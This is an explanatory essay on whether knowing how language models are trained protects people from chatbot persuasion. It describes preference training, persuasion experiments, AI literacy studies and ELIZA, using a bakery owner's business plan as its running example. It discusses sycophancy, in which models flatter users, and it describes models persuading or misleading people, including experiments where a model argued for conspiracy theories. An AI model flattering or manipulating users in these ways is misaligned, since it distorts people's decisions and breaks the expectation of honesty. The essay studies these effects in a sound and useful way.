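# Does knowing how language models work protect people from their persuasion?

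## What the claim says and how it is tested

A language model is a program that developers train first to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People ask them for facts, advice and opinions on their work, and the answers can change what people believe. Many assume that users who understand how these systems work will be harder to persuade or flatter.

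Suppose a woman who is about to open a bakery pastes her business plan into a chatbot, and it calls the plan brilliant. She knows that the chatbot's developer trained it on human ratings, and that people tend to rate pleasant answers highly. If the claim is right, this knowledge protects her because she remembers it, treats the praise as something most plans would have received, and stays about as confident in the bakery as she was before. But she might not think of the training when she reads the praise, or she might think of it and feel encouraged anyway. She could also dismiss the praise too readily, which would leave her worse informed if the plan really is good.

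### How developers train a language model

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful and may follow a question with more questions.

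Next, people write sample requests with good answers, and the developer trains the model on these until it answers in the same way.

After that, the developer trains the model on human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a tutorial in which people play the model through these three stages. Developers now add other kinds of training, but the preference stage matters most for flattery.

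The trouble is that the raters' choices are the whole signal. Raters who cannot check an answer go by how it strikes them, and an answer that agrees with them may strike them well. In the usual set-up the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose that two replies to the bakery owner, A and B, differ only in that A praises the plan, and that raters pick A 55 times in 100. A's score is then higher than B's by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training pushes the model towards high scores, with a penalty of strength β for straying from its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With β at 0.1 that factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to choose A half the time would now choose it about 88% of the time. These numbers are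 only an illustration. Real training does not reach the optimum, and developers can penalise flattery. But the example shows how a slight preference among raters can produce a strong tendency in the model. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted.

The bakery owner can learn from all of this that chatbots give praise easily, but she still won't know whether her plan is any good.

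### What a user might know

"Knowing how it works" covers several different things, and experiments mostly hand them to people one or two at a time. The bakery owner might know:

- that the speaker is an AI. Telling people this is disclosure.
- that the AI may have an aim, because somebody instructed it to sell or to convince. Telling people this is a warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told participants that models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate".
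- that the AI flatters, even when nobody has instructed it to.
- how developers train it, as set out above. This is mechanistic understanding. AI literacy is broader, and takes in the skill of using and judging AI.
- which tactics it uses, such as burying the reader in facts. Inoculation, or prebunking, teaches this by showing people weakened examples of manipulation, with rebuttals, before they meet the real thing.
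- what is true about the topic: rents, flour prices, how many bakeries close in their first year.

Psychologists use the term "persuasion knowledge" for beliefs about who is trying to persuade you, why and by what tactics. The theory behind Orchinik and Rand's warning is that recognising the intent to persuade creates resistance. Understanding how a model works contributes to that resistance only if the user infers from the model's training on ratings that its reply may be flattering them.

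Much of people's protection from persuasion might come from knowing about the topic rather than about AI. This makes surveys harder to interpret, because people who know a lot about AI may well know more about other things too. If they turn out to be harder to persuade, their understanding of AI may not be the reason.

### What would count as protection

Writers on AI use "persuasion" in a narrow and a wide sense. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses it for both, partly because people and AI systems trying to change an opinion tend to mix the two. In the wide sense, persuasion is a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices caused by what another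 party says. This sense fits the experiments better.

Flattery falls under that definition, but it pushes a user further in the direction she already leans, without giving her a reason. Arguments do give reasons, and in most experiments they push her away from her starting position. Orchinik and Rand, for instance, had their AI argue against each participant's starting position unless it was near the middle. A lesson that helps people resist opposing arguments might do nothing against a chatbot that agrees with them. It could conceivably make things worse if people learn from it to trust their first opinion.

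Researchers also measure both how people rate the AI (perception) and how much it changes their views (influence), which are easy to confuse. One can change without the other. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced the shift in people's political attitudes, while trust in generative AI ended up less than one point lower on a 100-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. A user could equally call a chatbot biased and still be persuaded as much as everyone else.

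A lesson on how language models work could make people resist all persuasion or only misleading persuasion. Suppose that a sound argument and a misleading one each move people ten points before the lesson. If both move them five points afterward, the lesson has produced resistance, and people learn half as much from the sound argument. If the sound argument still moves them ten points and the misleading one only five, the lesson has produced discernment, which is presumably what anyone teaching AI literacy wants. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it includes both good and bad persuasion, and many include only one. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this limitation in their own work. Their political questions mostly have reasonable arguments on both sides, and they leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to later studies.

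### The standard experiment

Most studies measure people's attitudes, assign them at random to different conditions, let them converse, and then measure their attitudes again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a large study of this kind with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In their attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on three items scored from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control. They exchanged typed messages, typically for six turns and 14 minutes, and rated the stance again.

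The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. A control group is needed because people's answers change even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Someone who answers 95 today is more likely to answer lower than higher next time, and without a control group that change would look like persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues used two different comparisons in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). For a Massachusetts ballot question on psychedelic drugs, the control group talked to an AI that argued cats are better than dogs. For the 2024 US presidential election, the study had no neutral chat and compared people who talked to a pro-Harris AI with people who talked to a pro-Trump one.

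Those designs measure how much the AI moves people. To test whether knowledge protects them, researchers also randomise who gets a warning or lesson before the conversation. If the AI moves people without the lesson by eight points and people with it by five, the lesson reduced persuasion by three points, or 38%. Random assignment matters more here than a perfect measure of persuasion. Orchinik and Rand point out that their before-and-after change is not a clean estimate of persuasion, because their AI chose its direction from each participant's starting attitude. Their comparison of warned and unwarned people is still clean because the warning was randomly assigned.

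Studies differ in what participants know at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was human or AI. Lin and colleagues told their US participants that they would talk to a neutral, non-judgemental AI and that the study was about how humans and AI interact. Participants learned only in the debriefing that the AI had been instructed to persuade them. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) described participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, which does not fit the published procedure. The US figures therefore describe people who knew they were talking to an AI but had been misled about its aim.

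### How to read the numbers

Papers report many results as points on a 0–100 scale. Simon illustrates a ten-point shift with someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. Papers often use "percentage points" both for shifts on such a scale and for the percentage of voters who change sides, but the two are different measures.

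Other studies report a standardised effect, which makes different scales comparable:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of group 1} - \text{mean of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The variant g corrects d for small samples. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, a five-point difference gives d = 0.2, which researchers usually call small. At that size, the average person in the higher group scores above about 58% of the other group. On a question where people mostly agree and the standard deviation is 15, the same five points give d = 0.33, so a larger d doesn't necessarily mean that attitudes changed more.

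Detecting a small effect takes a large sample. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/d² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of size d. That is 400 per group for d = 0.2 and 1,600 for d = 0.1. A study with a hundred people per group that finds no protection therefore hasn't ruled out a modest protective effect.

An average shift also doesn't show how many people changed their views. An average of two points could mean that everyone moved by two, or that one person in ten moved by twenty and the rest didn't move. A referee for Lin and colleagues' paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, made a similar point in the published review file, arguing that a partisan who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little and that the people worth studying are those who switch sides.

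### How large the influence is

Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. They used six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and tried to give the human debaters every advantage. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control chat, AI moved attitudes by about 13 points.

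| Human persuaders | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

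Volume seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

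Knowing about the issue might help people spot which of a chatbot's 37 claims is false, while knowing that the chatbot is persuasive does not. AI's persuasive lead over humans was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is only weak evidence that such knowledge helps, because the figures measure AI's lead rather than its total persuasive effect, and participants' knowledge was not randomly assigned.

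When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Lin and colleagues found much smaller shifts in the US presidential race. About 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI, and support moved two or three points towards its candidate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of Nature, note that this shift exceeds the average effect of political advertising and that about a third of it remained a month later. The Massachusetts ballot question produced double-digit shifts. In the Canadian and Polish elections, the share of people intending to vote for a candidate differed by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points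 depending on which side the AI took, compared with 2 to 3 points in the US presidential race. The US effect was probably smaller partly because most Americans had settled opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris long before the chat began.

People disagree about whether such effects occur outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them in the 2026 US midterm elections and found little; one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, guesses that AI's broad persuasive ability is between that of a median person and a median professional. Much of the doubt arises because campaigns struggle to get the attention that experimenters pay for. This doubt applies less to someone like the bakery owner, who opened the chatbot herself and asked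 for its opinion.

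## The case that understanding protects

The claim that understanding protects people is about as old as chatbots. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described one of the first, an MIT program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. He opened the paper by saying that such programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but that once someone explains the inner workings plainly enough, the "magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curio instead of as intelligent. Weizenbaum predicted that his explanation would change how readers saw ELIZA in this way, and he wanted it to.

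Weizenbaum explained that ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords, split it around the most important one, and put the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it matched "you" and "me", dropped everything before "you", and printed "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

Users read meaning into ELIZA's replies. Weizenbaum gave the program the role of a therapist because a patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum worried that if a machine can so easily keep up an illusion of understanding, people may also credit it with judgement that deserves belief. He hoped that explaining how the program worked would break the illusion,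 but Korducki recounts for History.com that users went on crediting ELIZA with understanding after learning how rudimentary it was.

ELIZA is also easier to understand than a language model. Its script fills two printed pages, and a patient reader can work out what it will print next. Someone who knows every stage of a language model's training still could not have written the model or predicted its assessment of a bakery. If understanding protects people from persuasion by language models, a partial explanation must be enough.

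In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022), an AI researcher at Imperial College London, recommends that users "repeatedly remind themselves of what LLMs really do". Under this description, for example, someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. After the model is trained on human preferences, the question becomes which likely words "users and raters would most approve of".

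When the bakery owner asks whether her plan is good, she is in effect asking for words that raters like and that tend to follow a business plan and a request for an opinion. "Brilliant" fits that request whether or not the plan is good.

Shanahan was writing about how far to trust these systems and did not discuss persuasion. Some readers took the paper to mean that a chatbot is "just" a next-word predictor. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explaining that the aim was to encourage caution with words like "believes", and that less caution is needed as systems become able to take in images, retrieve web pages and run code. Chatbots now do all of this. A user who learned in 2022 that a model cannot check its words against the world, and never revised that belief, would discount answers that the chatbot had looked up.

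Others have proposed different corrections. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating a chatbot's talk as pretend play, so that users take "I love this plan" as a line that suits a supportive character. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to the word "sycophancy" because a sycophant is a person who wants something and, they argue, a language model has no wants. They prefer "complacency", a tendency to go along with the user that comes from training data, reward signals and design. They argue that talk of sycophantic models will lead people to see models "as social actors with character traits" and to try to reform the model instead of questioning the rewards that shaped it. They want users to see models "not as flattering companions but as powerful yet complacent instruments". Their argument rests on the meaning of the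 words, and they report no experiment.

### The argument in three premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Part of a chatbot's influence comes from how people picture it: as a mind that has understood them, or as an oracle that knows the answers.
2. Knowing how the model works corrects this picture.
3. People with a corrected picture give the chatbot's words less weight.

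To test the first premise, researchers would show people the same words, vary how they picture the source, and see whether those who picture a mind or an oracle change their views more. To test the second, they would give a lesson to a randomly chosen group and check whether it makes their descriptions of the machine more accurate. To test the third, they would correct people's picture of the machine, give them both sound and bad advice, and measure their beliefs.

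All three premises could be true and the protection still tiny, because the losses multiply. Suppose a chatbot moves attitudes by 13 points, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Suppose also that half of this comes from the picture, that a lesson corrects the picture for half of the people who take it, and that half of those then stop giving the words extra weight. The lesson reduces persuasion by

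$$13 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

With a standard deviation of 25 points, that is d = 0.065, which by the usual rule of thumb would take about 3,800 people in each group to detect. The halves are invented, but they don't seem especially pessimistic.

### Does the picture carry influence?

*LLMorphism* (2026) cites several studies in which users attributed mental states to language models, including capacities associated with experience. It is much less clear whether this makes users easier to persuade.

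Some evidence comes from DebunkBot, a chatbot that Costello and colleagues instructed in 2024 to argue people out of conspiracy theories those people had named. Belief in the theories fell on average, but some people resisted. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on a reading of the transcripts that looked at how people resisted and what they thought they were talking to. Some resisters treated the chatbot as a naive person. One told it that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth", and another wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Some believed that liberals program all AI chatbots, and one was sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

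These people had a low opinion of the machine and gave its words little weight, as the argument predicts. But resistance mattered most among the participants most invested in their theory, and someone who has decided not to change their mind can always find a reason to distrust the chatbot. To find out whether the distrust or the resistance came first, researchers would need to ask people beforehand how they picture the chatbot. Wardle and colleagues complain that most persuasion experiments don't ask this.

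The transcripts also count against the hope that understanding brings discernment. One participant, whom DebunkBot was trying to talk out of a conspiracy theory, complained that it believes whatever people write down. The participant had a partly correct idea of how training on text works, and used it to keep believing the theory.

Results from Hackenburg and colleagues count somewhat against the first premise. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI, though some probably guessed. The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared once it had to write at human length and speed. If much of its influence comes from the number of claims it makes, it could persuade even someone who has an accurate understanding of how the AI works.

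### Does knowledge correct the picture?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which mostly found that people who know less about AI are keener on using it. In four polls from the same paper, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite. All 36 executives at a European insurance company also said they would aim AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

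Their first study compared 27 countries, using an index of national AI talent to measure AI literacy and an Ipsos survey to measure receptivity. The index combines job titles, coding activity and coursework, and the survey included questions such as whether AI products make people's lives easier. Agreement was about six percentage points lower for each doubling of a country's talent score, or about four after adjusting for level of development. This is weak evidence about individuals, since a country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI.

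The other six studies tested people directly. Tully and colleagues wrote a 25-question multiple-choice test on how AI works, where companies use it, good practice and regulation. They also had Claude and ChatGPT write questions on 17 competencies from earlier research, and made a second test from the best ones. In the table, "low" means one standard deviation below the average score and "high" means one above. The gaps are approximate values calculated from the published slopes.

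| Participants | Questions in test | What they reported | Low scorers compared with high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | 25 | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | 0.4 higher |
| 401 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks | 17 | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | 0.4 higher |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | 25 | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | 0.9 higher |
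| 1,000 people from Prolific, a recruitment site | 17 | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI (1–7) | 0.2 higher |
| 1,099 Mechanical Turk workers | 25 | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | 0.4 higher |
| Some of the 1,006 members of a consumer panel, given tasks that call for human traits | 17 | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks (1–7) | 0.7 higher |
| The other members of that panel, given tasks that do not | 17 | As above | 0.5 lower |

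Tully and colleagues' explanation is close to Weizenbaum's. Someone who can't see how a program could predict whether a joke is funny may suppose that it has a sense of humour, and find this magical. Someone who knows about pattern matching doesn't need to suppose this. In the representative US sample, participants rated their agreement with seven statements, including that AI "seems like wizardry". Low scorers agreed more, by about 0.8 points out of seven, and this difference statistically accounted for between a tenth and three tenths of their greater preference for AI. In the Prolific sample, low scorers also reported more awe at AI. Magic and awe together accounted for at least half of the gap in preference, which was much smaller in that sample.

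The consumer-panel study tested this explanation better because the researchers assigned the tasks at random. Some participants considered work that seems to need human traits, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while others considered work in the same fields that doesn't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Low scorers were keener than high scorers on using AI for tasks like the editorial, and the reverse was true for tasks like fact-checking. This is about what one would expect if magic drives the difference.

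So people who know more about AI find it less magical, which supports the second premise as far as a correlation can. Tully and colleagues measured literacy but did not try to change it, which they note is difficult to do meaningfully in a short time. General knowledge could explain the result, since it correlated at 0.51 with AI literacy, but controlling for it in the study of past use barely changed the result. Careless answering could also explain it. People who click without reading get low test scores and give ratings nearer the middle of every scale, so they look enthusiastic about AI where most people lean against it and reluctant where most lean towards it. Attention checks removed some careless participants but perhaps not all.

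Other writers doubt that knowing how language models work corrects people's view of them at all. *LLMorphism* cites older research by Nass and Moon, in which people applied social rules to computers even though they knew the machines were artificial. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to technology, as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise. Their own evidence, the growing use of human terms in hundreds of thousands of research articles, is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who writes that a model "believes" something may only be using shorthand.

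### Using AI and believing it

The main objection to drawing on Tully and colleagues here is that they measured willingness to use AI, and a person can use a chatbot without believing it. A student could have a chatbot write the poem about falling in love in Venice, one of the study's writing assignments, without changing any opinions. Someone who has avoided chatbots for years might try one and believe all of its answers. Willingness does affect exposure, because a chatbot has more chances to sway people who use it often, but then knowledge protects people only by keeping them away from chatbots.

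The results even hint that understanding AI makes people easier to persuade on factual matters. In the Prolific sample, high scorers rated AI as more capable than low scorers did, and on the consumer panel they were the ones who preferred it for tasks like fact-checking. Chatbots seem to persuade largely through factual claims. If a user who understands AI trusts it more with facts, she may give those claims more weight, even if she no longer thinks of it as having a mind.

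One of the five tasks in the US sample was designing a business plan. Low scorers were more willing to hand such tasks to an AI, but nobody asked whether they would also be more likely to believe its praise for a plan they had written themselves.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people build up knowledge about persuasion and use it to cope with attempts to persuade them. The model has become a standard theory in consumer psychology and advertising, and *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) reviews the work that followed.

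Protection depends on recognising the attempt to persuade. Suppose a shop assistant tells you that a jacket suits you. You can take this opinion as evidence about the jacket until you recognise it as something assistants say to sell jackets. Then it is mainly evidence about the assistant, and you treat whatever comes next differently, perhaps by looking for the catch or texting a photo to a friend.

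People can cope with persuasion without resisting it. Friestad and Wright discuss how consumers use sales attempts to refine their attitudes to the product and the seller. A shopper who recognizes a salesperson's compliment as a tactic can still learn from the salesperson that the jacket is wool. So persuasion knowledge could in principle make people more discerning, if they can tell which parts of a message to discount.

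The theory applies to chatbots only if somebody has an aim. Somebody clearly does when a person has instructed the chatbot to persuade, and Orchinik and Rand's warning, which roughly halved persuasion, told people that a chatbot might have such instructions. Flattery is harder to fit into the theory, because often nobody has told the chatbot to flatter. The advice to stop calling models sycophants might even backfire. People discount a sycophant's praise because they know he wants something, so if they learn that the machine wants nothing, they may take its praise as impartial.

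Germani and Spitale have a possible answer, that the motive can belong to the company. They describe developers who exploit a model's agreeableness to keep users comfortable and engaged. A user who knows about the training on ratings and this commercial interest can treat praise as a tactic without believing that the model itself intends to flatter.

The bakery owner still has to remember what she knows about the model while she reads its praise, which is presumably why Shanahan wants users to remind themselves repeatedly. Germani and Spitale suggest a less demanding exercise for students, who would write a leading prompt and a balanced one on the same topic and compare the answers. The bakery owner could ask for the strongest case that her bakery will fail alongside the strongest case that it will succeed. She would be using her knowledge of the model to get a better answer instead of trying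 to discount a bad one, which could help her even if she tends to believe whatever she reads.

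## The case that understanding does little, or does harm

Weizenbaum expected his explanation of ELIZA to break its spell, but he sounded much less hopeful ten years later in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and "surely knew it to be merely a computer program", yet after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

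There are three reasons to doubt that understanding protects people. People may react to a talking machine automatically, without using what they know about it. A chatbot may persuade mainly through the facts it supplies, and learning how it was trained doesn't show those facts to be false. And knowledge may make people so confident that they stop being careful.

### Automatic reactions

The secretary's story is weak evidence by itself. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, quote a 1967 version in which Weizenbaum wrote, "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine." They wondered whether she was a composite of several users or a running joke at MIT, though they later became fairly certain of her name. Even if the story is accurate, she may just not have wanted her boss to read what she typed. People want the same privacy for a diary without thinking it understands them.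 The users who still credited ELIZA with understanding after learning how it worked are more relevant, but feeling understood by a program doesn't show that they believed what it said.

Psychologists began testing such reactions in the 1990s. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of experiments and argued that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers", without considering whether the rules make sense for a machine. In one experiment, people rated a computer tutor more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when they answered on paper or on another machine, apparently out of politeness.

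*The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004) sets out the explanation behind this research. People react to a talking machine before they think because, for thousands of years, anything that engaged them socially was alive and usually human. They can suppress the reaction if they stop to analyse it, but nobody can analyse every reaction. Critics had assumed that only people who didn't understand computers would behave like this, but Chiasson answers that the participants were knowledgeable and had used computers extensively.

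Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether flattery from a computer works. Their 41 participants were computer-literate undergraduates who played twelve rounds of a guessing game, as Chiasson describes. The student thought of an animal, and the computer tried to identify it by asking yes/no questions. It usually guessed wrong and then asked the student to suggest a question that would help next time. What happened next depended on the student's group:

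- One group received praise for their suggestions. The researchers had told them that the computer's feedback came from comparing them with hundreds of other participants.
- Another group received the same praise, but the researchers had told them that the feedback was random and had nothing to do with what they typed.
- The remaining students received no praise, only a prompt to begin the next round.

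Everyone then rated the experience on ten-point scales. Students who received praise felt more powerful, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the game more and were more willing to continue than students who received none. This held even for the students who knew the praise was random. Those students knew more than the bakery owner, who has only a general reason to doubt her chatbot's praise.

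But to find out whether the knowledge helped, we have to compare the two groups that received praise. With about 14 students in each, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or larger, by the usual rule of thumb. The knowledge could have halved the effect of the praise without the researchers noticing. Fogg and Nass showed that praise still affected students who knew it was random, but they couldn't show that knowing this made no difference.

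Chiasson also reports that when the computer criticised people's suggestions, those who believed the criticism was random dismissed it, while those who believed they had earned it felt worse about themselves. This is hard to explain as a purely automatic reaction, because people did use what they had been told about the feedback when it was unpleasant. Perhaps people use what they know about a machine mainly when they want to reject its message. If so, a bakery owner who likes hearing that her plan is brilliant has little reason to think about how the chatbot was trained.

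Experience with computers may even make people more susceptible. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, describe their earlier study, in which only experienced computer users reacted to a computer's flattery as people do to flattery from humans. They tended to believe it, felt better and rated the computer's performance more highly. In an informal survey, most computer users had expected experience to have the opposite effect.

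Their 2005 experiment makes this harder to interpret. Sixty students received suggestions from a computer, which some believed was on their team. Johnson and Gardner found no effect until they split the students by experience. Among the 28 experienced students, those with a computer teammate followed its suggestions less than the others did. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, had found the reverse, that students who expected to share a computer's evaluation followed its advice more. Johnson and Gardner suggest that their experienced students treated the computer as a disappointing member of the team. That could be right, but a theory that can explain both more influence and less is hard to test. Besides, experience in these studies meant having used computers a lot, which doesn't require knowing how they produce their output.

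Other experiments suggest that what people believe about the machine does matter. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. In another study that Chiasson summarises, researchers asked some users of a computer tutor to think about its programmers and others to think about the computer. Those who thought about the programmers found the tutor less friendly and effective, but they could keep the programmers in mind only with effort. Shanahan's advice that users remind themselves repeatedly might therefore work better than a single lesson, at least for changing how people rate the machine.

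### Persuasion through content

Before their contest between AI and debaters, some of the same researchers studied what makes AI persuasive. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction to persuade, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

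The strategies that produced more checkable claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion. This suggests that a lesson on how models are trained may focus on the wrong thing. Suppose a chatbot tells the bakery owner that there is no other bakery within a mile. She may know that the model produced this sentence one word at a time, but she can't use that to work out whether there is another bakery.

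A chatbot can also mislead people with mostly accurate claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When it argued in favour, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a further experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, and belief still rose by 4.6 points. Its claims in that experiment averaged 86 out of 100 for accuracy, although automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. A user who knew that language models make things up would have found relatively little to object to.

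After the conversations with the unconstrained models, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in another conversation. Belief fell by 19 points in one experiment and 15 in another, to below where it had started. The rebuttal may have caused most of the drop, but learning of the deception may also have helped. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some participants only the rebuttal and tell others only that the AI had misled them.

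Even if knowing about the topic protects people better, knowing about AI need not be useless. Someone who realises that a source presents only one side should give its claims less weight, even if she can't refute any of them. Suppose that an even-handed adviser finds five independent points in favour of the bakery, and that each is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the plan is good as if it is bad. Together they multiply the odds that the plan is good by

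$$1.5^5 \approx 7.6$$

An adviser who looks only for good news will find favourable points about almost any plan. If each point is only 1.1 times as likely to turn up for a good plan as for a bad one, the five together multiply the odds that the plan is good by about 1.6. The owner should still become slightly more confident, but much less than if she thought the adviser was even-handed.

This helps only if she knows that the chatbot is being selective and in which direction. Knowing that it was trained on human ratings gives her some reason to expect points that favour her own opinion, but she can't learn from this that a political campaign has instructed the chatbot to support a candidate. Orchinik and Rand's warning about such instructions reduced persuasion, so people can evidently discount arguments without refuting them.

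It is also unclear whether people weigh the claims one by one. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, more of its claims were false, but it became no more persuasive. Some listeners may take a large number of facts as a sign of expertise. That is reasonable with a human speaker, since someone who can cite 25 facts about rail fares has probably studied them. A language model can produce 25 facts about almost anything, so a user who understands this should be less impressed. Knowing how the model works could then reduce persuasion even when its influence comes from the number of claims. The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims alone, which leaves both explanations open.

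### False security

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross gave the name "bias blind spot" to a similar tendency to notice biases in other people more readily than in oneself. In one of their studies, people who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading how the tendency to overrate oneself might have affected them.

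A lesson about flattery could fail in the same way. The bakery owner might learn that chatbots praise everyone's plans, think of a friend who would fall for this, and decide that her own plan really is brilliant. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* notes that even obviously manipulative compliments work, though most people think they can tell sincere compliments from insincere ones fairly well. People who know a lot about AI could well be prone to what psychologists call the "illusion of invulnerability", the belief that they are harder to persuade than they really are.

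Still, misjudging one's own resistance isn't harmful unless it changes what one does. The most likely harm is that people stop checking. Suppose that bad advice moves an untaught user by ten points when she doesn't check it and by four when she does, and that she checks half the time. On average it moves her by seven points. A lesson then makes her more sceptical, so unchecked advice moves her by only eight points, but she feels safe and now checks one time in ten. The average becomes

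$$0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 4 = 7.6 \text{ points}$$

She gives unchecked advice less weight than she used to, but bad advice now sways her more on average. The numbers are invented, and a lesson could just as well encourage people to check more.

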